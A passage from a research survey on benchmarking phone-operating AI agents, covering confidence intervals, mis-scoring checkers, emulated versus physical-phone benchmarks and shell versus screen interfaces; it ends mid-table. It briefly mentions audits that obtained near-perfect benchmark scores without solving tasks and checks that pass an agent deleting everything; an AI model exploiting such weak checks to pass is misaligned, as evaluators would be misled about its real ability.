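Here m is the average number of tasks per app, and ρ measures how strongly results within an app are correlated, from 0 to 1. AndroidWorld has 20 apps, so m is about 5.8. If ρ were 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, the 116 tasks would count as about 59 independent tasks, and the interval for a score of 80% would run from 68% to 88%. If ρ were 1, they would count as 20, and the interval would run from 58% to 92%.

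The simple interval is probably too wide for predicting only how the agent would do on the same 116 tasks again. Some tasks are near-certain passes and others near-certain failures, so chance affects the success rate less than the interval allows for.

To allow for these differences, D'Oro and colleagues use a hierarchical bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the results:

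1. Compute a success rate for each app and average these rates, so that an app with many tasks counts no more than an app with few.
2. Within each app, draw the same number of task templates at random, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. For each template drawn, redraw from its variations (such as different data or colours), and then from the attempts at each variation.
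4. Recompute the overall score and repeat the process 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

In a simulation based on DigiWorld results, redrawing only the attempts gave intervals that contained the true score 17% of the time. Redrawing the variations as well raised this to 56%, and redrawing the templates too raised it to 95%. In a milder simulation, redrawing all three gave intervals that contained the true score every time, so they were wider than necessary.

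The method does not resample the apps, because the researchers chose them deliberately rather than at random. Its interval therefore applies to other tasks in the same apps, and the success rate in an app outside the benchmark is more uncertain.

Minitap's early version passed 91 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks with one seed and 102 with another, so a single run could have given either 78.4% or 87.9%. Treating all 232 attempts as independent gives an interval from 77.8% to 87.5%. Minitap's developers instead resampled tasks first and then runs, and got a wider interval, from 76.7% to 89.2%.

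Zhang ran every agent on three seeds and reported how much the scores varied. Under AndroidWorld's own step limits, ScopeAct led M3A by 81.0% to 79.3%, a difference of about six successes in 348 attempts. ScopeAct's score had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds, so this lead could be due to chance.

### When the checker is wrong

Running more attempts does not correct for a checker that scores them wrongly. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models independently judged each attempt from its reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the attempts, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed, without seeing the models' answers.

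Of the 150 verdicts, 23 were wrong (15.3%, 95% Wilson interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of these, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected its work. In the other seven, the task or its environment was broken. The table breaks down the wrong and unclear verdicts. Apart from OSWorld, the benchmarks test agents on websites or web-based office software.

| Benchmark | Attempts | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
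|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The causes differ between benchmarks. WebArena compares the agent's answer with a stored text, and it marked a correct list of five recommended books as a failure. AssistantBench sends agents to the open web, where one agent searching for a restaurant met a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA. OSWorld's checks rejected some valid alternative solutions, and one task required the battery percentage although the virtual machine has no battery data. All 57 OSWorld attempts came from OSWorld-Verified, so these faults remained after XLANG Lab's repairs.

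OSWorld's checks rejected correct work in 8 of 57 failures, or 14%. If that share held for every agent, correcting the error would raise a score of 80% by about 3 points and a score of 40% by about 8, because the weaker agent has more failures. But the share probably rises as agents improve, because faulty checks keep rejecting correct work after agents have learned to do the tasks that are checked properly. The estimate is also rough, since it comes from only 57 failures.

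The verdicts of Dong and colleagues also depend on judgment. On the 104 attempts that everyone reviewed, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% with one language model as reviewer to 20.2% with one group of people. The two models found 14 and 10 cases of correct work being rejected when they could see screenshots, but 8 and 6 without them.

The audit could not detect false passes because it sampled only attempts with failing scores. False passes inflate a score, so they offset the correction for false failures. For the agent with 80% on OSWorld, the correction of about 3 points would disappear if only 3.5% of its passes were undeserved.

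A benchmark's success rate may include false passes. In one OSWorld task, the agent must clear the user's YouTube history. *OSGuard* (2026) adds other browsing history that the agent should keep, and checks that it is still there. The original check alone can pass an agent that deletes everything. D'Oro and colleagues cite audits in which researchers obtained near-perfect scores on major benchmarks without solving any tasks.

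Giving a checker deliberately wrong work can reveal false passes. *Screen2Bench* (2026), a method for building tasks from screen recordings, alters a correct sequence of actions by removing one action, typing different text or choosing the next option in a list. The checker must reject every altered version, as well as the correct end state of every other task. Such a test can catch careless checks, but it covers only the mistakes that its designers thought of.

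The audit included no phone benchmark, but other researchers have found faults in AndroidWorld's checks. Zhang reports that the checks reject valid results in five task templates. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* describes an expense task in which the source file marks the entries to copy by adding "Reimbursable" to their notes. The checker requires the notes without that word, and all 24 early runs failed. The developers then gave the agent a general rule that such markers are not part of the record. The rule is sensible, but it shows how an agent's score can rise when its developers learn which reading of the instructions a checker accepts.

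### Five design principles and the benchmark built to meet them

D'Oro and colleagues propose five principles for building benchmarks, called PRISM. They rated ten existing benchmarks, and none fully met all five principles. The table gives their ratings for AndroidWorld, OSWorld and DigiWorld.

| Principle | Requirement | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | DigiWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged verification | Check the system's internal state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
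| Realistic environments | Use apps as complex as real ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integrity-checked configurations | Verify automatically that every task is possible, consistent and not already done | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Sandboxed execution | Need no outside services and reset exactly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multifactorial variability | Vary several things independently | Partly | No | Yes |

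AndroidWorld gets only partial credit for integrity because its set-up code prepares each task but no program checks all the random versions in advance. In two of its calendar tasks, the agent must find the next upcoming event, but the randomly drawn time may already have passed. DigiWorld tests for such problems before any agent runs. For example, it checks that an account holds enough money for a transfer, and it drops any version that would pass before the agent acts.

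AndroidWorld gets partial credit for variability because its seeds change only the details of a task, and OSWorld gets none because its tasks never change. DigiWorld has 387 task templates and over 3.2 million possible combinations of settings, from which testers sample. At the planned 20 attempts per template, testing one model takes 7,740 attempts, compared with 116 for one run of AndroidWorld.

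Some of the ratings look too high. OSWorld gets the top rating for sandboxing, although many of the problems XLANG Lab repaired came from live websites. AndroidWorld gets the same rating, but tasks that clear the phone's storage also delete the offline map that later map tasks use, so an agent's result can depend on the order of the tasks.

D'Oro and colleagues wrote the principles and the rating rules, and also built DigiWorld, the only benchmark that meets all five principles. Their rules give only partial credit for realism to purpose-built apps that are not copies of real products, but DigiWorld's apps are purpose-built and get full credit. AndroidWorld uses real apps that people can install, so it may be the more realistic test. The replay result does not depend on these ratings and is still strong evidence that varying the starting state defeats simple memorisation.

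## Emulated phones and phones in daily use

A benchmark is realistic to the extent that its apps, content and interruptions resemble those on people's own phones. It is reproducible if an agent faces the same conditions on every run and identical work always gets the same grade. Emulated tests such as AndroidWorld are strong on reproducibility, but they usually leave out commercial apps and therefore most of the logins, pop-ups, permission requests, CAPTCHAs and changing content that phone users deal with.

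Live apps bring these back, but testers have less control over them. *AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that commercial apps can change between test runs. Search suggestions differed, and a shopping cart was available in one environment but not in another. An agent could therefore fail on a second run even if it had not got any worse.

Researchers have tried several ways around this conflict. MobileWorld replaces commercial apps with open-source ones, and AppSim-Bench replaces them with imitations. AndroidDaily and MobileWorld-Real use physical phones and have a model judge the screenshots.

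### MobileWorld: open-source stand-ins

Alibaba researchers and academic colleagues released MobileWorld in December 2025. Its 201 tasks use 20 apps on an emulated phone, with Mattermost standing in for Slack and Mastodon for X. The researchers run the servers for these apps, so a script can check a server's database for a sent message. Scripts check 47.3% of the tasks this way and another 36.8% by reading the phone's storage. Most of the remaining tasks are checked by comparing the agent's written answer with a stored one.

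In 62.2% of MobileWorld's tasks, the agent has to use more than one app. *MobileWorld* reports that its tasks require 27.8 steps on average, nearly twice as many as AndroidWorld's. That figure is the average length of GPT-5's attempts, including failed ones, with a cutoff at 50 steps, so it reflects GPT-5's mistakes as well as the length of the tasks.

Two groups of tasks require more than operating apps. In 45 tasks, the instruction leaves out a fact the agent needs. The user might ask the agent to email "Hello" to Kevin when Kevin's address is nowhere on the phone. The agent has to ask for it, and GPT-4.1, playing the user, supplies the missing fact but refuses any other help. Another 40 tasks require an outside tool. The agent might fetch a software project's description through a GitHub tool, then open Mattermost and send a colleague a summary.

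The table gives some of the launch scores in per cent. In the harnesses, a large model chose each action and described the button to press, and a smaller grounding model, UI-Ins-7B, found the button's coordinates.

| Agent | Kind | Overall | Interface only | Asking the user | Outside tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Harness | 51.7 | 54.0 | 62.2 | 51.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Harness | 46.3 | 55.6 | 24.4 | 48.6 |
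| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Harness | 43.8 | 47.8 | 37.8 | 50.0 |
| Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS | Single model | 20.9 | 26.3 | 32.4 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Single model | 9.5 | 12.8 | 4.4 | 5.4 |

The best harness scored 51.7% overall and the best single model, Doubao, scored 20.9%, but these figures overstate the gap. Doubao's overall score is lower than both of its category scores, which is possible only if the outside-tool tasks, which it did not attempt, count as failures. On the interface-only tasks, the scores are 54.0% and 26.3%.

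Most of the remaining gap seems to come from the models rather than the harness. A later MobileWorld update tested newer models without the separate grounding model. On the interface-only tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 47.8%, the same as in the harness, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 51.3%, about four points lower than in the harness.

### Vague and personal requests

An agent can handle a vague request badly by guessing or by asking too many questions. When a user wanted the driving distance to Tianjin "from my hometown", one agent entered Shanghai without asking. On vague tasks, Gemini 3 Pro asked an average of 0.36 questions per task and completed 24.4% of the tasks, while GPT-5 asked 1.11 and completed 62.2%.

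MobileWorld has a measure that penalises both mistakes:

quality = Σ (sᵢ / cᵢ) ÷ (V + U)

For each vague task i, sᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if not, and cᵢ is the number of questions it asked. A vague task on which it asked nothing contributes zero. V is the number of vague tasks, and U is the number of other tasks on which the agent asked an unnecessary question. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds, asks exactly one question on every vague task, and asks none on the others. GPT-5 scored 0.40, and Doubao scored 0.13 because it often asked redundant questions.

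These tasks are easier than real ones in one respect, because the simulated user always has the missing fact and always replies. A real user might answer "the usual place". KnowU-Bench's habit-based requests are closer to this, but a script can't fully score them, even on an emulator, because the right answer depends on a person's preferences.

*Benchmarking General Mobile Assistants in Challenging Real-World Scenarios* (2026) describes two other benchmarks that involve personal requests. PSPA-Bench has instructions written for particular users, and iOSWorld keeps a user's data on a simulated Apple device across tasks.

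### MobileWorld scores since launch

Most later scores cover only the interface-only tasks, which now number 117, so the comparable launch figure is 55.6%, not 51.7%. *Trace2World* (2026), published in October, lists 74.4% for Kimi K3, 76.1% for UI-Venus-2-27B and 82.1% for Qwen-UI-Agent-27B.

The MobileWorld team reports on its blog that Claude Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 by 15.5 points on 161 tasks, and that the largest source of the gain was Opus 4.7's better ability to break out of loops.

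The top score, 82.1%, needs more caution. Zhou, Tong and colleagues (2026), who trained the leading model, belong to the Alibaba group that made MobileWorld. Their *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes a training environment built on MobileWorld's own, with the same 20 apps. The score is good evidence of skill in those apps, but weaker evidence of how the model would do in apps it had never used.

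### AndroidDaily: a model as judge

*AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 94 commercial apps on physical Android phones. The 350 tasks include booking a car, comparing products and editing videos, and some are as vague as "play something funny". The researchers prepared logged-in accounts and gave each agent one attempt per task, with at most 60 steps and 40 minutes.

Scripts can't read these apps' internal data, so each task has a written guideline that lists what the agent must do, sets standards for any text or media it produces, and lists what it must not do. If the user asked only to preview an order, an agent that pays for it fails, even if it chose the right goods.

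A judge model then applies the guideline. It goes through the screenshots and actions in order and records relevant facts, such as a price that appears on only one screen, because the final screen often no longer shows the evidence. Then it checks its notes against each part of the guideline and gives a verdict.

Sui and colleagues compared the verdicts of the judge, which ran on Gemini 3 Pro, with human labels that had gone through three rounds of review. The table shows how many attempts received each combination of verdicts.

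| | People: success | People: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: success | 188 | 86 |
| Judge: failure | 25 | 580 |

The judge's verdict matched the human one on 768 of 879 attempts (87.4%). People had marked 666 of the attempts as failures, so a judge that failed every attempt would still have matched 75.8% of the time. Of the 274 attempts the judge passed, people had marked 86 (31%) as failures, usually because of a small detail the judge missed, such as a wrong item or an unmet condition.

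The effect on a score depends on how good the agent is. In this sample, the judge passed 12.9% of failed attempts (86 of 666) and failed 11.7% of successful ones (25 of 213). If both rates held for every agent, then:

measured rate = 0.883 · p + 0.129 · (1 − p)

where p is the agent's true success rate. A true rate of 20% would appear as 28%, and a true rate of 70% as about 66%. The two kinds of error cancel at around 52%. The judge would therefore make weak agents look better, strong agents look slightly worse, and the gap between them look smaller. The rates can't be quite the same for every agent, since one scored 9.7%, below the 12.9% that even a complete failure would get under this formula.

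People find these verdicts hard too. On 100 visually ambiguous attempts, the judge agreed with the reviewed labels 73% of the time, and five non-experts with the same guidelines agreed 56 to 67% of the time. With GPT-4o as the judge, agreement on the full set fell to 65.6%, and the number of failed attempts marked as successful rose from 86 to 279.

### General and specialised models

General-purpose models got the best AndroidDaily scores. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for all tasks and for tasks that need at least two apps.

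| Model | Kind | All tasks | Two or more apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 62.0 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 58.6 | 41.9 |
| Seed1.8 | General | 46.3 | 36.5 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | GUI-specialised | 42.3 | 24.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | General | 33.1 | 23.0 |
| Step-GUI-30A3 | GUI-specialised | 29.7 | 17.6 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | GUI-specialised | 21.6 | 7.4 |
| MAI-UI-8B | GUI-specialised | 9.7 | 1.4 |

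Sui and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how well the models recover from problems. When a pop-up appeared or a page loaded slowly, the strongest general models changed their plan or went back, while the specialised models tended to carry on as before or repeat the same steps. The specialised models also made mistakes that they could avoid outside the agent's fixed format. One tapped a dish of scrambled eggs with tomatoes when it was looking for pizza, although it correctly said there was no pizza when asked a plain question about the same picture.

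Most of the specialised models are also much smaller than the general ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of specialised training. The ranking is not settled either, since the Qwen-UI-Agent model that leads on MobileWorld is specialised and has 27 billion parameters.

Its makers also report 97.5% on AndroidDaily. The best score in the benchmark's own paper was 62.0%, but the two figures almost certainly come from different versions of the test. *Trace2World* lists the 97.5% in a table for an earlier version with 235 tasks. Step-GUI-8B scored 52.5% on that version and 29.1% on the later 350-task version.

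### MobileWorld-Real: physical phones and Chinese apps

Zhou and colleagues also built MobileWorld-Real, which has 409 tasks in 104 apps from the Chinese market. Agents work on physical phones with real accounts and live content. They can ask the user for information or hand over the phone for steps such as a CAPTCHA.

Five judge models vote on whether each attempt succeeded, failed because of the agent, or failed because of the environment, such as an expired login or a broken network. The success rate excludes environment failures.

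In a check of 666 attempts, the judges' majority verdict matched human labels 92.8% of the time. Wrong passes and wrong failures nearly balanced, with an implied success rate of 73.8% (473 of 641 attempts) from the judges' verdicts and 73.9% (471 of 637) from the human labels. This suggests the average is reliable, although the errors might not balance for any one agent.

Leaving out environment failures makes the comparison between models fairer, but it raises the score above the success rate a user would experience, since a user whose login has expired still doesn't get the task done. People marked 29 of the 666 attempts as environment failures. Counting those as unsuccessful would give a success rate of 70.7%.

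The next table compares ten models on MobileWorld's interface-only tasks and on MobileWorld-Real. All the figures are percentages from Zhou and colleagues.

| Model | MobileWorld | MobileWorld-Real |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent (27B) | 82.1 | 92.2 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 73.2 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1 | 85.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.5 | 84.7 |
| Qwen-UI-Agent (35B-A3B) | 65.0 | 87.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 62.3 | 72.7 |
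| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.1 | 86.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.6 | 62.6 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 43.9 | 32.4 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-30B | 17.1 | 33.0 |

Nine of the ten models scored higher on the physical phones than on the emulated ones, so a more realistic test is not necessarily harder.

Scores on the emulated test predicted the models' broad order but not every comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro was four points behind Qwen 3.7 Plus on the emulator but more than 13 points ahead on the phones. GUI-Owl led UI-Venus by 27 points on the emulator, but the two were level on the phones. Someone who used only the emulated scores to choose a model for a real phone could have chosen the wrong one.

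The winning model's developers also wrote the tasks, ran the phones and designed the judge. They kept the test tasks out of training, but they trained the model on the same system that runs the benchmark, their own collection of over 100 phones and more than 150 apps. The model had probably practised in many of the 104 test apps. That familiarity could plausibly account for its lead over Seed 2.1 Pro, which is 3.5 points, or about 14 tasks. It is much less likely to explain why a 27-billion-parameter model performs about as well as the large commercial ones.

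### What goes wrong on physical phones

Zhou and colleagues reviewed every failure by Qwen 3.7 Plus on MobileWorld-Real and AndroidDaily.

| Cause | Share of failures (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread the screen | 24.7 | Tried to delete the grey hint text in a search box |
| Did not find a function | 19.5 | Kept revisiting the same few pages |
| Pop-ups and blocked pages | 18.2 | Followed an advertisement away from the task |
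| Repeated useless actions | 14.3 | Alternated between two screens |
| Trouble with sliders and pickers | 9.1 | Swiped past the right date in both directions |
| Lost track of progress | 6.5 | Did a finished part again |
| Other | 7.7 | Stopped too early |

An emulator with clean apps would miss most of the failures caused by pop-ups, but it can reveal many of the others. In one of MobileWorld's examples, an agent renaming the files in a folder forgot which ones it had done and renamed them again.

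The researchers attribute the failures to too little training on real phones. This explanation fits the pattern, but the review covers only one model and doesn't compare versions trained with and without real phones.

### AppSim-Bench: imitations with a readable state

AppSim-Bench, released in September 2026, has 557 tasks in 17 imitation apps, including versions of WeChat, Amazon, Spotify and WhatsApp. Coding agents wrote candidate apps from screenshots and specifications, and people corrected them. Because the researchers control the data behind each app, each task starts from the same state every time and a script can check the outcome.

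Seven people compared real and imitation apps without knowing which was which. With single screenshots, they couldn't decide in 46.3% of 510 trials, and they mistook the imitation for the real app in 19.0% of the rest. With sequences of screens, they couldn't decide in 35.7% of 255 trials and were wrong in 15.2% of the rest, so they identified the real app in more than half of the sequence trials. The imitations look similar to the originals, but an attentive person can often tell them apart.

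Claude Opus 4.7 completed 50.3% of the tasks, just ahead of Gemini 3 Pro (49.9%) and GPT-5.5 (49.7%). The best specialised agent, MobileAgent-v3.5, completed 31.4%. Opus 4.7 completed 58.9% of the tasks that take a person up to five steps and 28.2% of those that take eleven or more. Of all the tasks, 28.6% were not solved by any of the 19 agents.

Some of those unsolved tasks may be faulty, as were many of the tasks that every agent failed on AndroidControl. Feng and colleagues attribute the unsolved tasks to gaps in the agents' abilities, but they acknowledge that they did not measure how many bugs remain in their apps.

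They left out live feeds, personal recommendations, slow networks and many functions that the tasks don't need. With fewer functions, an agent has fewer wrong places to go, which could make a task easier than in the real app. The benchmark also has no tasks that span several apps, which were among the hardest for most agents on AndroidDaily.

### Which failures each design can detect

| Design | Failures it can detect | Failures it can miss |
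|---|---|---|
| Emulator with open-source apps (AndroidWorld, MobileWorld) | Wrong recipient, wrong amount, missing record | Trouble with advertisements, CAPTCHAs, expired logins and crowded commercial screens |
| Imitation apps (AppSim-Bench) | The same errors, in layouts close to those of commercial apps | Trouble with slow pages, changing feeds and moving between apps |
| Physical phones with a model as judge (AndroidDaily, MobileWorld-Real) | Getting stuck on live interruptions, or doing something forbidden on the way | Small errors that the judge overlooks, and changes that no screenshot shows |

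If an agent orders two phone chargers instead of one, a script that reads the shop's database can catch the mistake every time, provided its author thought to check the quantity. A judge catches it only if the quantity appears on a screen and the judge notices it. But if the agent opened a private conversation on the way to the shop, a script that reads only the final order would miss that, while a judge that follows the whole attempt could catch it.

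Some benchmarks check intermediate results as well as the final one. *How GUI Agents Fail* argues that even these benchmarks give little information about what happens between the checkpoints.

Success rates also count all failures equally. AndroidDaily forbids some harmful actions, and a person watches each run and can stop an agent that is about to do something irreversible. But an agent stopped before paying for the wrong flight loses as much in the final score as one that never found the booking page.

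## Screen taps, shell commands and function calls

A state check inspects only what changed on the phone, so an agent can often pass it without tapping the screen. Some agents on OSWorld typed commands in a terminal instead of using the mouse, and AndroidWorld includes a function that sends a text message directly. If commands and functions work better than taps, phone agents may need to tap less often than tapping benchmarks imply.

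### Three ways to delete a file

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, compare two ways of deleting a video from a phone's Movies folder. An agent that uses gestures needs seven steps to open the Files app, go through the menu to the folder, search for the video, delete it and confirm. An agent that uses a shell, the text interface to an operating system, needs three commands, sent through ADB. The first, `ls`, lists the folder, `rm` removes the file, and a second `ls` shows that the file is gone.

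A third option is a named function, an operation that an app or the operating system offers to other software. A file manager could offer a function called "delete file" that takes a folder and a file name. The model would output the function's name and those two arguments, and software would delete the file. This takes one step, but someone must have already written the function.

Gestures need no preparation by anyone else, because the app already has a screen. Shell commands need special access to the phone, and the agent has to know or find out where the data is. Functions need a developer to decide in advance what agents should be able to do.

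### The case for working through the screen

Nearly every app has a screen because people need one to use it, whether or not the developer planned for AI agents. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions*, call gestures a universal interface, though their own system adds other kinds of action. Google took a similar view in McCullough (2026), *The Intelligent OS*, announcing functions and screen automation together because many interactions have no dedicated integration yet. According to Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system*, the target app needs no explicit code for screen automation.

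The history of accessibility metadata suggests that developers won't fill the gap quickly. Rawles and colleagues found in 2023 that the labels apps provide for screen readers are often poor or missing. An agent that works from screenshots can operate without these labels. Functions take more work to provide than labels, so they could be even patchier, although developers may have a stronger commercial reason to make their apps available to an assistant.

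Some tasks can't be done without the screen, camera or microphone. Gu and colleagues found no shell solution for 13 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks and 16 of MobileWorld's 117 interface-only tasks. These include copying a receipt from a photo, drawing freehand, recording audio, and reading details that appear only inside an app, such as a shopping-cart total.

Working through the screen also keeps an app's safeguards in place. The Files app shows a confirmation prompt before it deletes the video, but "rm" deletes it immediately. Google's automation lets the user watch the agent's progress and take over at any point.

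However, an agent that can operate any app may still not be allowed to. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found that Google's assistant can automate only apps on a list that Google controls. In November 2026 the list had 114 apps on the stable version of Android 17 and 134 on a test version. In India it included the food delivery app Zomato but not its rival Swiggy. Nothing about Swiggy's screens obviously explains the difference, so this product's coverage depends on Google's permission as well as the agent's ability.

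### Shell agents on AndroidWorld and MobileWorld

Gu and colleagues tested three coding harnesses (Claude Code, Terminus-2 and mini-swe-agent) with four commercial models. These agents saw only text from the terminal, without screenshots or an accessibility tree. Their prompt contained general advice about Android but nothing about particular tasks or apps. The researchers also re-ran three GUI agents under the same conditions, with three seeds for every agent. The table shows success rates in per cent and average steps per task.

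| Agent | Interface | AndroidWorld | Steps | MobileWorld | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | Shell | 71.8 | 15.2 | 51.9 | 30.2 |
| mini-swe-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Shell | 70.7 | 12.1 | 43.6 | 33.5 |
| Terminus-2 with GPT-5.3 Codex | Shell | 63.2 | 7.1 | 36.2 | 24.5 |
| Terminus-2 with MiniMax M2.7 | Shell | 55.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 32.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | Screen | 69.3 | 15.5 | 43.2 | 34.7 |
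| MAI-UI-8B | Screen | 68.1 | 18.4 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Screen | 57.8 | 17.4 | 13.3 | 25.6 |

The best shell agent led the best GUI agent on AndroidWorld by 2.5 points, or about three tasks, which is little more than the variation between seeds. Its lead on MobileWorld was 8.7 points, or about ten tasks, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

The best shell agent saved almost no steps on AndroidWorld, even though the file example takes three steps instead of seven. The prompt told it to find and inspect the relevant data, make the change and verify the result. In an unfamiliar app, the searching and checking can take many commands. An agent that already knew where everything was would be much faster.

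Gu and colleagues estimated how much faster shell commands could be by building shell solutions with help from a language model. These solve 88.8% of AndroidWorld's tasks in an average of 3.7 steps, and 86.3% of MobileWorld's. Three outside professionals reviewed each solution to make sure it did not take the answer from the checker's code. But the researchers allowed up to five tries per task, with the checker's result available after each one. The results therefore show that most tasks have a command-line solution, but they don't measure how often an agent would find one on a single attempt.

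Shell agents and GUI agents also fail on different tasks. On the 103 AndroidWorld tasks that have a shell solution, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scored 80.9% and GUI-Owl 71.6%. Together with the overall scores, these figures imply that Claude Code passed none of the 13 tasks without one, while GUI-Owl passed about half. On the 16 MobileWorld tasks without a shell solution, GUI-Owl passed about three quarters.

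In another test, Gu and colleagues wrapped the raw commands in four simple tools for querying databases, reading files, writing files and finding files. With these tools, GPT-5.3 Codex's AndroidWorld score rose by 14.3 points in Terminus-2 and 11.8 in mini-swe-agent, while the other models' scores changed by at most 1.4 points. Some of Codex's failures had come from quotation marks in the text of a note, which can break a shell command. The tools handled quotation marks automatically, so Codex no longer failed on tasks it could otherwise complete.

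### How much of the lead comes from the interface

The GUI agents ran on open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, while the two best shell agents used Anthropic's large commercial models. The four shell agents in the table share the same kind of interface, but their scores on AndroidWorld ranged from 55.2% to 71.8%, and the one using MiniMax M2.7 scored lower than all three GUI agents. Gu and colleagues attribute the strength of shell agents to the approach rather than to any one agent, but the choice of model clearly matters a great deal.

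Other groups' results don't settle the question, because the models and harnesses differ as well as the interface. Zhou and colleagues, who built the Qwen-UI-Agent model, got 67.5% on the same 117 MobileWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.8 as a GUI agent, compared with 51.9% for Opus 4.7 through the shell. But on AndroidWorld, *Qwen3.8-Omni* lists a GUI score of 62.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, below the 70.7% that Sonnet 4.6 reached through the shell.

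On MobileWorld, Gu and colleagues also gave the shell agents tools to query the database behind the benchmark's apps and to run commands on the server. A real user's agent wouldn't have this access to an app like Slack, so the MobileWorld scores may overstate what a shell agent could do with commercial apps.

Gu and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks favour screen control because their designers started from tasks that people do by tapping. To cover tasks that are awkward on a touchscreen, they had a language model draft 45 of them, and three phone users checked the drafts.

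| Kind of task | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changing many items at once | 10 | Delete every .apk file in Downloads |
| Filtering by several conditions | 10 | List expenses above my average spending |
| Totals and rankings | 10 | Name this month's three largest expense categories |
| Combining several apps | 9 | Check whether anyone texted during yesterday's meetings |
| Hidden system information | 6 | List the apps with permission to see my location |

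Three shell agents completed 60.7 to 68.9% of these tasks, and the three GUI agents completed 22.2 to 33.3%. The shell agents averaged 10.7 steps and the GUI agents 18.6. The researchers included a task only if they had a working shell solution for it, but they did not require a working GUI solution. The result is good evidence that commands serve some of people's needs much better, but it does not show how often those needs arise.

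The gap was largest on tasks involving totals and rankings, where the shell agents' success rate was about 52 percentage points higher, because a database query can add up a column that would fill many screens. It was smallest, at about 30 points, on tasks that changed many items, since an agent can still tap through the items one at a time.

No GUI agent completed more than 11% of the tasks that combine several apps. Gu and colleagues call this a structural limit of working from one screenshot at a time, but it may instead be a limit of the models they chose. On AndroidDaily, two of those models completed 1.4% and 7.4% of the tasks involving at least two apps, while Gemini 3 Flash completed 59.5% through the screen.

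### Who can use these commands on a real phone

ADB is off by default. The phone's owner has to turn on developer options and USB debugging, then approve the computer that connects. Ordinary apps do not normally have this access. Android also keeps apps from accessing each other's private data, and on consumer phones even the ADB shell usually can't open that data. Test emulators usually allow much wider access.

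The file example would still work on an ordinary phone with ADB switched on, because the shell can read and write the storage that holds the Movies folder. Reading an expense app's database usually wouldn't work, and many of the shell solutions for AndroidWorld and the 45 new tasks depend on that kind of access.

An agent may also need special status to operate other apps through the screen. According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, an assistant that uses Android's new screen-automation framework must come preloaded by the phone's manufacturer and hold a privileged permission. The framework opens the target apps on a virtual display in the background, up to six per session. A research agent that sends taps through ADB needs neither preloading nor that permission, so its benchmark score doesn't show whether a company could offer the same agent to the public.

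### Agents that choose between taps and commands

Lee and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison than Gu and colleagues because they used one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, throughout. They tested it on 335 tasks in 29 apps, from AndroidWorld and two other phone benchmarks. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs. The overall scores and steps cover all three benchmarks.

| Available actions | AndroidWorld | Overall | Steps |
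|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures | 69.8 | 74.7 | 8.13 |
| Gestures and shell commands | 74.4 | 77.0 | 7.83 |
| Gestures and generated tools (DroidTool) | 77.3 | 79.2 | 6.50 |

Adding shell commands raised the overall score by 2.3 points, about the same as the variation between runs. DroidTool, the researchers' own system, raised it by a modest 4.5 points and cut the number of steps by a fifth. Gestures alone were enough for about three quarters of the tasks.

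DroidTool uses the same model to build its tools before the agent starts work:

1. The model reads documents in which human experts have described where each app keeps its data, and proposes useful operations, such as creating, reading or deleting an entry.
2. It turns each proposal into a detailed specification and then a Python function, which acts on the data through ADB.
3. It writes tests, and software runs them on an emulator.
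4. It repairs the tools that fail, and the system retests them. The agent receives only the tools that pass.

The tests run tools in sequence because some tools need conditions that others create. One test might create an entry, read it back and then delete it. With this method 113 of 121 proposed tools passed, compared with 82 when the researchers tested each tool separately on an emulator. During the benchmark tasks, 90.2% of tool calls ran without an error.

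DroidTool reduces the work of writing tools, but people still have to write the documents. Its tools also depend on how an app stores its data, so an update could break a tool without changing anything on the screen. Because the tools work through ADB, they are subject to ADB's limits on ordinary phones.

In *PhoneHarness*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the rule that it should use a command or tool if a reliable one can do the job, and otherwise hand a limited task to a second model that works through the screen. The agent would use the shell to delete the video, but it would need the screen model to copy a receipt from a photo.

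The table compares PhoneHarness with two other agents on 124 tasks, with results in per cent. Seed2.0-Pro worked directly through the phone's interface, and PhoneHarness used the same model as both controller and screen worker. MobileClaw is another harness with access to tools.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Seed2.0-Pro alone | MobileClaw | PhoneHarness |
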